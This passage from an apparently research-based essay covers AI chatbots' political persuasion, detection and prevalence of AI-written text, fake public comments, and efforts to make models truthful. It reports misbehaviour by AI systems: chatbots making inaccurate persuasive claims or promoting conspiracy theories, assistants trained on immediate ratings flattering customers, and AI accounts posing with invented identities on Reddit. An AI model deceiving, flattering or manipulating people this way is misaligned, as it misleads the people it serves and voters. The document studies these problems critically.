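The scores also mix falsehood with one-sidedness. The fact-checking model gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Trump's firm convictions and to one praising Harris's transparency, and it called the Harris passage "subjective and heavily biased". In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee asked whether the claim that Trump managed the pandemic well could be fact-checked at all. Part of the gap may therefore reflect disputed praise rather than invented facts.

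When one side's claims contain more errors than the other's, the errors are less likely to cancel out, which is a particular problem for epistemic democrats, whatever the exact size of the difference. Another referee noted that accuracy was unrelated to persuasive success in this study too.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

A persuasive model can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, answering those reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. This counts against the view that people simply reject facts that threaten their identity.

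Such corrections also work on more ordinary errors, but how well they work depends partly on whether people think the model is neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected people's beliefs, but a short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect by 28%. Politicians who call chatbots partisan could therefore weaken accurate corrections as well as propaganda, though most of the effect remained despite the warning.

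Costello and colleagues later found, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A lack of supporting facts need not make a false theory much harder to defend, because a model can keep producing claims after the true ones run out, and listeners may not notice the change. Whether a conversation leaves someone better informed therefore depends heavily on who wrote the model's instructions.

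### From a paid survey to a campaign

All these experiments gave the chatbot a voter's attention, which campaigns struggle to get. Listeners in the debater experiments earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes. A resident who gets an unexpected message about the levy can delete it. One of Lin and colleagues' referees pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. But participants in the 2025 policy experiments averaged seven exchanges, even though they could stop after two and still be paid in full.

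The persuaders in the debater experiments were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A neighbour someone has trusted for years might be more persuasive than a champion debater, and perhaps more persuasive than an AI. The experiments also used only text, so they don't show how a chatbot would compare with someone talking to a resident at the door.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 policy experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn vote, but one in the two weeks before the vote could matter.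 Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer.

There is some evidence that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say. In the last of the debater experiments, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away part of a small bonus is also a much easier decision than changing one's vote.

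Reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose the town has 10,000 voters and the levy's supporters get 5% of them to talk to a chatbot. If the conversation raises support among them by 3 percentage points, as in the American experiment, the campaign gains 15 votes. With an effect of 9 points, closer to those in Canada and Poland, it gains 45. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. An advertisement that raised support by half a point would still gain 50 votes if it reached all 10,000 voters.

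The net effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper found the results mildly reassuring because the alternatives include cable news, social media posts and the ill-informed theories of friends and relatives. A resident who would otherwise have read only the $900 rumour might learn something even from a chatbot that gets 30% of its claims wrong, but one who would have read the council's notice would probably be worse off.

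## AI-written text in public forums and its effect on debate

Letters, posts and articles written by a language model change what the public reads, unlike a chatbot's private argument with one person. The worry about such text usually combines three claims: that there is a lot of it, that it is worse than what it replaces, and that it has made public debate worse. The evidence is strong for the first claim and mixed for the second, and hardly anyone has tested the third.

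### How detectors work and how they err

Nearly all estimates of how much text is AI-written come from detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a given text. Some measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to use more predictable words than people do. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine writing to distinguish the two.

The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that leading models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% of the texts when a model was given five passages by a particular author and imitated the style.

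Those passages were about 500 words long, and most forum posts are much shorter. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of detectors, included short texts. Chicago Booth reports that the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

False alarms from AI-text detectors matter most where AI text is rare. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) ran a free version of the detector Pangram on English web pages from before 2022, when models wrote almost nothing online, and it flagged 4.5% of them. It caught about 72% of the model-written text in other English samples. Suppose a town forum has 1,000 posts and a model wrote 10 of them. At those rates, the detector would flag about 7 of the 10, plus about 45 posts by real residents. Someone who counted flags would conclude that AI wrote about 5% of the posts, when the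 true figure is 1%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates, because

share flagged = (AI share × share of AI text caught) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

If the same detector flagged 20% of pages, the true share would be about 23%, because at that level the AI pages it misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags. The correction works for large collections, but it can't show whether a resident wrote a letter that the detector flagged.

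### A quarter of web pages

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure using the same archive and the same free detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages only in English. Pew didn't correct for AI-written texts that the detector missed, but at the error rates above, doing so would raise its figure only to about 14%, even with no false alarms. Most of the gap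 probably comes from how much AI editing each team required before counting a page. Pew's method flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a stricter setting that would also miss more lightly edited text.

AI-written text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, since much of the web is old. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The Pew Research Center similarly found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though it notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

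Most of the pages with AI text have few readers. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. The least connected group includes sites for a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The two least connected groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. AI text appeared on about 6% of pages on American government sites. So a resident who reads the council's notice about the levy is less likely to encounter AI text than one who reads an obscure site about water charges.

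### Newspapers, opinion pages and political forums

AI-written text can enter local debate through newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. When the researchers checked 200 flagged articles from different papers, they found a disclosure of AI use in only seven.

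At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, a detector flagged AI text in 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Guest writers, including senators, governors and chief executives, used AI far more than regular columnists did. Nearly all the flagged pieces mixed human and AI writing, and the detector can't show whether a senator, for example, used a model to tidy a paragraph or to supply the argument. False positives are unlikely to explain the rise in flagged opinion pieces, because the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 from before December 2022.

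For social media, the most recent figures come from Pangram itself. Its browser extension checks posts as people scroll, and some users agreed to share the results. ThePrint reports that this produced data on more than a million posts. The Decoder gives the share that Pangram judged to be fully AI-generated from April to June 2026:

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
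| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These figures describe what the extension's users saw. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* points out that this is useful because it measures exposure rather than everything posted. But people who install an AI detector may read different things from other people, and the company has a commercial interest because it sells the detector. The table also leaves out posts under 50 words, though many people argue about politics in posts that short.

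Replies seem to be mostly human-written. Pangram's data put the share at 98% on Reddit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), an earlier study of 51 Reddit communities, found the least AI text in communities devoted to discussion. In r/politics, AI text made up at most 1.28% of the comments examined in any month from 2022 to 2024. The researchers suggest that people who go there to give their own views have little reason to let a model write for them.

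That estimate was deliberately cautious, because La Cava and colleagues counted only long comments that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested the same detector on text from known models and found that the detector didn't reliably recognise machine-written comments. Low counts from Reddit are therefore weak evidence that its political arguments contain little AI text.

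### Is it worse than what it replaces?

Newspapers offer the most direct comparison of accuracy. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. Part of this gap may be due to the newspapers rather than the models, since small newsrooms use AI more and have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

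The effect on what readers see is smaller than one might expect from those numbers. If the rates hold for the whole collection, about two AI-generated articles and four or five human-written ones in a typical 100 would contain an invented claim. AI text made the news less accurate, but people still wrote most of the faulty articles. That would change quickly if small papers went from 5% to 50% AI-generated articles without checking them any better.

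Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link across the web as a whole between the amount of AI text in a month's new pages and the rate of false statements, though most of the Americans they surveyed believed there was one. The test used only 33 months of data, so it could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. It also covered every kind of page, and false statements about a local business do less harm to democracy than false statements about voting.

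Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more positive in tone, scoring 0.70 for positive sentiment, about twice as high as other pages. This could matter in a debate about a levy, because a cheerful article may accurately describe safer water and new jobs but never mention a pensioner who can't afford $90.

Experiments with writing aids show that an aid's effect on a discussion depends on what it does. In a 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control and offered one person in each pair AI suggestions for rephrasing messages more politely or showing that they had understood the other side. The other person rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opponents' views, but positions on guns did not shift measurably. Those offered suggestions still chose what to argue and whether to accept them.

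In a 2025 experiment, Anders Møller and colleagues put 680 Americans into small online discussions, some with AI tools that suggested replies, proposed conversation starters or commented on drafts. Some tools made people write more, which a platform that judged them by the number of posts would have called a success. But participants found the discussions lower in quality and less authentic, and the tools also made the conversation worse for people who hadn't used them.

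Readers outside experiments seem less bothered by AI-written text, at least when nobody tells them that is what they are reading. La Cava and colleagues found that comments flagged as AI-written received about as many net upvotes as human ones. The flagged comments also tended to be warmer and to praise other people more. But upvotes are a poor measure of whether a comment helped anyone reason, for much the same reason that users' ratings are a poor measure of an assistant's accuracy.

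### Writing alike and writing with a slant

In a 2026 review, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues argue that language models are making human expression and thought more uniform. Models reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, and millions of people use the same few models to draft and reason. Groups benefit from members who approach a problem differently, so a town could lose some of that variety even if each resident's letter became clearer.

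There is some direct evidence that AI makes writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that short stories whose writers had received ideas from AI were rated more creative but were more alike. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar web pages were in meaning and found AI-written pages 33% more similar to one another than other pages. The absolute difference was small, 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1, as one would expect of pages on thousands of unrelated subjects. Nobody has shown that the range of political opinion has narrowed as a result. The town would more plausibly lose variety in the reasons residents give. Fifty residents who oppose the levy on different grounds might all send the council the same four points.

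An AI writing assistant can also shift its users' opinions while they write. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. These people argued for that answer more often in their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found similar shifts on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't measurably reduce the effect.

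The researchers built the slant into these assistants, so the results don't show that ordinary ones push opinion in any direction. They do show that a slanted assistant can shift people's opinions in a way that disclosure would do little to prevent. A resident who signs a letter written this way can truthfully tell the council that it expresses her view.

### Letters to officials

Fake public comments are older than language models. In 2017, America's telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used ordinary software to submit 7.7 million of them under invented names.

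Crude campaigns of this sort tend to repeat themselves, which helps officials spot them. Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to submit 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the federal agency what he had done so it could discard the fake comments.

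Legislators also have trouble telling AI-written text from human writing. In a field experiment in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by the model GPT-3. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the machine-written emails than for the student-written ones. Newer models write far better letters than GPT-3.

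In 2025 Southern California's regional air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing its plan to phase down gas water heaters and furnaces. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organised the campaign through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help generate messages. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written anything. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5. The plan also had real opponents who worried about costs, so it isn't clear that the comments changed the result.

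The harm in such cases comes mostly from impersonation. A resident who speaks little English and asks a model to put her objection into good prose is still telling the council what she thinks. A campaign that signs her name without asking falsely presents its objection as hers, even if every sentence about the levy is accurate. Checking with the supposed senders, as the Californian staff did, is therefore the right test, but it is slow, and many genuine senders never reply.

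Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that public comment periods weren't much of a debate even before AI. Thousands of people state their views without answering anyone else's, and agencies struggle to learn much from the duplicates. They want models to sort and summarise contributions so far more people can take part in real deliberation. But they acknowledge that AI summaries often under-represent minority views, which a council would be least likely to hear about otherwise.

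### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit community with several million subscribers, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts there to post more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

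In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the accounts earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. The comparison favors the AI accounts, because they wrote a careful reply each time, while the human baseline included every casual commenter on the forum. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how persuasive models are. The more interesting result is that the accounts operated for months without the community exposing them, even though people go to the forum specifically to examine arguments.

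The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers told them. They complained to the university and made the matter public in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had read each comment before it was posted. They also said that they had to break the community's rule against undisclosed AI to study the question, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The moderators answered that nobody had consented to take part, and that other researchers had studied AI persuasion using the forum's old posts without experimenting on its members.

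The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

The moderators had the better argument. Much of the harm came from the invented biographies, because readers reasonably give special weight to someone who says she has lived through what she describes. The biographies were false however good the arguments were, and nobody in the discussion could have checked them. The dispute also made people on the forum wonder which earlier conversations had been real.

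### Advertising and foreign campaigns in 2026

Candidates were using AI well before the midterms. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and posts on X by American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 105,000 images as AI-generated. Challengers used somewhat more AI than incumbents. They found only one disclosure of AI use on the campaign websites and none in 505 posts on X with flagged images.

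Detection also missed a lot here. Among 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, 48% had no flagged content. Some of them, though, will have bought tools for organising phone calls or transcribing meetings, which leave no trace in a campaign's public text.

Paid advertising grew much faster. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a Wesleyan Media Project count of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 election cycle. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing Poynter, that spending to promote AI-generated ads had reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads.

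Much of this was ordinary advertising made more cheaply. Fortune reported in October that campaigns used AI for purposes ranging from replacing stock footage to making deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. More than 70% of the 220 AI-made videos that the Wesleyan project had found by October 11 didn't disclose the use of AI. An AI-generated picture of a happy family misleads voters about as much as a photograph of paid actors would. Inventing a statement by an opponent is much worse, because the opponent then has to spend campaign time denying it. The spending totals include both kinds of ad. They measure how widely campaigns distributed the ads and are weak evidence of how many votes the ads changed.

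Foreign governments also used language models. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

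The two campaigns' reach varied with the method. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators got their articles published, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. Both campaigns did best when they borrowed credibility from a research centre or a real news outlet, a much older technique than generating text. OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, so its reports would not include a campaign that ran an open model on its own computers.

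### Suspicion of genuine text

Even a small amount of AI text could damage debate if people begin to doubt what their neighbours write. Some evidence comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures and other media are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that the odds of members mistaking a genuine post for AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds of them correctly identifying an AI post rose at a similar rate, so members had become more likely to answer "AI" whether or not a post was genuine, without getting better at telling the two apart.

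People who join such a community are more suspicious than most, and judging a picture is different from judging a letter. But the harm from false suspicion is clear enough. Visokay and colleagues describe how the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and no one has settled the matter. A resident whose neighbours dismiss her letter as machine-written would find it just as hard to prove them wrong.

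Suspicion can also send people towards sources they have reason to trust. Filipe Campante and colleagues tested this with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Some readers took a quiz that showed them how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. Their trust in news fell, including in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Yet they visited its website about 2.5% more often in the following days, and five months later slightly more of them were still subscribers.

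When fakes are common, it makes sense for readers to trust unknown sources less and to rely more on outlets that check their material. This helps established newspapers, but it doesn't help an unknown resident with something true to say about local pipes, because she has no reputation to distinguish her from a machine. It may not help a small local paper either, if its readers discover that it has been publishing AI-written articles without telling them.

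### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already cheap to produce, and there were far more of them than anyone could read. They argued that limited demand and attention restrict the effect of these stories, since most people see little misinformation and the minority who seek it out can already find plenty. They also thought more convincing fakes would add little, because existing misinformation persuades its audience without being well made.

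AI-generated misinformation seems to have played a small part in the elections of 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election and no evidence that they had changed the result.

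Some of the 2026 evidence fits this argument too. Most of the growth in AI text has been on sites that few others link to, and the Iranian comments went largely unread. Platforms also block a lot of automated text before anyone sees it. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that LinkedIn stopped billions of automated comment attempts in a few months, although the platform still came out worst in Pangram's figures. People have not abandoned public forums for chatbots altogether, either. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* found that requests for information on Reddit did not fall after ChatGPT's release, but its detector is weak on comments, so it is hard to be sure that all of the activity is human.

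Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments found AI more persuasive than expert debaters, accept much of the point about reach. They note that the number of people who see a message online varies far more than how persuasive it is. They are less confident that people will protect themselves by dismissing AI-written arguments, because studies haven't found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

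Other developments are harder to reconcile with the sceptics' argument. Campaigns can buy attention, and in 2026 they spent heavily on showing voters AI-made ads. Assistants and search summaries can also now pass on the contents of an obscure page to people who never visit it, so it is no longer safe to assume, as the sceptics did, that a page without readers does no harm. ChatGPT's error about a congressional district in Georgia, for instance, came from a small voter-guide site.

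Limited demand and reach also protect small forums less than national ones. A few dozen fake posts would go unnoticed in the debate over a presidential election. But if a town council received 60 letters about a water levy, one person with a language model could add another 60 in an afternoon, and the council would probably read them all. Researchers have concentrated on national elections and the largest platforms, so there is very little evidence about debates this small, even though smaller newspapers already publish the most AI-written news.

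## Whether training, design or law can make models truthful enough for public debate

A council that receives 60 machine-written letters can do little about the model that wrote them, but lawmakers and the company that trained the model can do more. How much they can achieve depends on whether indifference to truth is inherent in language models or results from choices that people could change.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, thinks much of language models' false output is built into how they work. A model learns the patterns of a language, which can express falsehoods as easily as truths, so some of what it writes will naturally be false. Giving a model reference documents helps, but it can override them with patterns from the far larger collection of text it learned from. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to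 tell the truth?*, agree that models tell the truth only incidentally, but blame this largely on incentives, because developers treat truthfulness as one goal among many.

Models' errors seem to come partly from pre-training and partly from what researchers reward afterwards. Kalai and colleagues proved that pre-training alone leaves some errors, but the AI shop assistant that learned to say yes got worse because of what the researchers rewarded. Fisher argued that models need not bullshit if developers build in checks.

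### Ratings that come after the purchase

Customers in the shop experiment gave the assistant's answers good ratings before they could find out what they had bought. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a later rating, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who buys something or leaves. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the customer wanted. The customer rates the conversation after learning this outcome. The outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant promised, so the assistant doesn't get a better rating by raising the customer's hopes.

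To see how this changes the incentive, suppose a customer asks about a feature that isn't on the assistant's list. On the spot, she gives 5 points for a confident "yes" and 4 for "I don't know, so check the label". The assistant should therefore always say yes. If she waits until she has opened the box, she gives 5 points for a "yes" that was right, 1 for a "yes" that was wrong, and still 4 for "I don't know". When the chance that the product has the feature is *p*,

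average rating for "yes" = 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

This beats 4 only if *p* is above 75%. Late ratings therefore discourage guessing in much the same way as the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

Liang and colleagues tried the method on small Llama models and then had 200 people shop with help from the resulting models. A shopper scored −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 for a television when a suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

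| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two assistants about equally. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it tested its flattering update on users.

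Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On a general test of hallucination, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. Sycophancy hardly changed, going from 0.685 to 0.667 on a scale where lower is better. These models were old and small, so the results are weak evidence of how much today's assistants would improve.

The idea is also harder to apply to politics. A customer takes home the television she chose, but one resident's vote has almost no effect on whether the levy passes. A resident who rated her assistant a year later would mostly be rating the result of the vote. A developer would do better to check whether each claim had come true. The first water bill would show whether the claim about the price was right. Job figures would be available within a few years, but people would still argue about whether the levy had caused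 them, and no later event would settle whether the levy was fair.

Simulating the future instead would bring in the simulator's assumptions. Liang and colleagues correctly point out that an assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation it can't influence. But in their shop, a product list determined the facts. If a model had to simulate the town's economy after the levy, the assistant would learn to match that model's economic assumptions, including any mistaken ones.

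A more direct remedy is to penalize an assistant during training for agreeing with its user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the raters' preferences rather than to any failure in learning them, and describes such a penalty as fairly straightforward if developers can reliably detect agreement. It is less clear whether they can apply it without losing the other benefits of training on preferences. A crude penalty would also punish an assistant for agreeing with a resident who correctly thinks the levy is $90. To avoid that, the detector would have to check her belief against the actual levy.

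### Written rules and how well models follow them

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also argues that its analysis supports training models on explicit rules, which don't inherit raters' biases. Developers already publish such rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains instructions for the company's models, with commentary for human readers. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

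OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and businesses can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI reasons that requiring people to ask for a different factual stance keeps the change visible.

That works when the person making the request also reads the answer. But if the levy's supporters build a chatbot on an OpenAI model, they write its instructions, which residents never see. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover a campaign's chatbot.

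A stricter rule applies to campaigns. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a ban on helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views" separately from the rules that users can change. This ban would stop a campaign's supporters from having a model write one message to frighten parents and another to frighten homeowners. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that such tailoring added little to persuasion. Telling models to pile up facts persuaded people more but made the claims less accurate, and a ban on targeting would not prevent this.

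Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about lying. Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider polite. The standard applies only to sincere assertions, though, so Claude may write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. Barristers defend their one-sided arguments in the same way, but the defence fails when readers don't know the essay is one-sided, for example if the user posts it on a town forum as a neutral summary. Both companies want their models to be even-handed on politics by default.

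OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec, its rules for how they should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results on 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so the newest model tested still broke the rules on about one prompt in eight.

These percentages cover everything in the rules, including whether a model answers only in haiku when told to, and give every prompt equal weight. Guo and Wolfe report that honesty improved along with most other areas, but they used simple, everyday prompts, not the persistent pressure that makes assistants give up correct answers. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. They checked the marking guides against human judgements, which reduces but probably doesn't remove the risk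 that the grader favoured its own style.

In this test, models that reason at length before answering mostly followed the rules better than faster models released at about the same time. But *Machine Bullshit* reports that prompting models to reason step by step led them to produce more empty rhetoric and more paltering. That is a reason not to rely on longer reasoning, which may help a model present a weak answer more persuasively as well as find a better one.

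OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not always follow its published rules. It tries to write rules that are up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and it says training can accidentally teach behaviour that the rules forbid. Outsiders can still use the rules to call a flattering answer a fault by the company's own standard.

### Models that run the meeting

Developers can also design a model to help a group talk, instead of answering one resident at a time. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in a 2024 paper. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The machine drafts several statements that the group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticise the statement, and the machine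 revises it.

In the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK discussed subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. Sharoff notes that the machine included minority criticisms in its revisions, but that support still tended to shift towards the majority's position.

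Like an assistant trained on ratings, the Habermas Machine is designed to win approval. But the approval has to come from people who disagree with one another, so it can't tell Maria that the levy is wonderful and David that it is a swindle. It could still win their approval with a statement vague enough for both of them to accept.

Flechtner (2026) objects in *The Deliberative Deficit* that people's rankings show that a statement is acceptable to them, but not whether they took in one another's reasons or the machine simply found words that nobody minded. Flechtner thinks the result is open to both readings, though not wrong, and suggests a measure that could help distinguish between them.

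The measure is the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as "old pipes are a health risk", and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, using correlations. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs)

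Suppose Maria and David rate the considerations very differently, with a correlation of −0.4, and their rankings of the options also correlate at −0.4. The gap between the two correlations is zero and the index is 1, because their disagreement about the levy follows from their disagreement about what matters. If their ratings of the considerations had correlated at 0.6 while their rankings of the options stayed at −0.4, the gap would be 1 and the index −1. A good discussion should therefore raise the index even if nobody changes sides.

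Flechtner applied the index to groups of five AI agents that discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the 1,980 runs, the agents only filled in the survey twice, as a baseline. In the other 1,320, they were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, scoring 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On health care reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden, discussion lowered the index.

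The agents' opinions also started out only about a third as far apart as people's, and moved slightly further apart, while people's moved closer together. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles drawn from real participants. This made the agents' starting views more diverse than people's, but the index still didn't rise.

Some of the sameness arose because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions. Groups that mixed models from different companies were more diverse, though only about half as diverse as people. The results are strong evidence against replacing citizens with simulated ones, but much weaker evidence against using a model to help real residents talk, because the residents would supply the disagreement.

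Enríquez and colleagues defend that second use. They argue that it would cost less than a deliberative poll, which needs trained facilitators, a venue and payments to participants. Even a well-funded poll reaches only a few hundred people. A model could prompt thousands of people to think again before they post, group their contributions by theme, and flag abuse, while leaving the conclusions to them. They also want developers to stop judging such tools by user satisfaction, because people may prefer agreement to a productive argument. They think a model should make information easier to get but leave people to weigh it themselves, even though that is slow.

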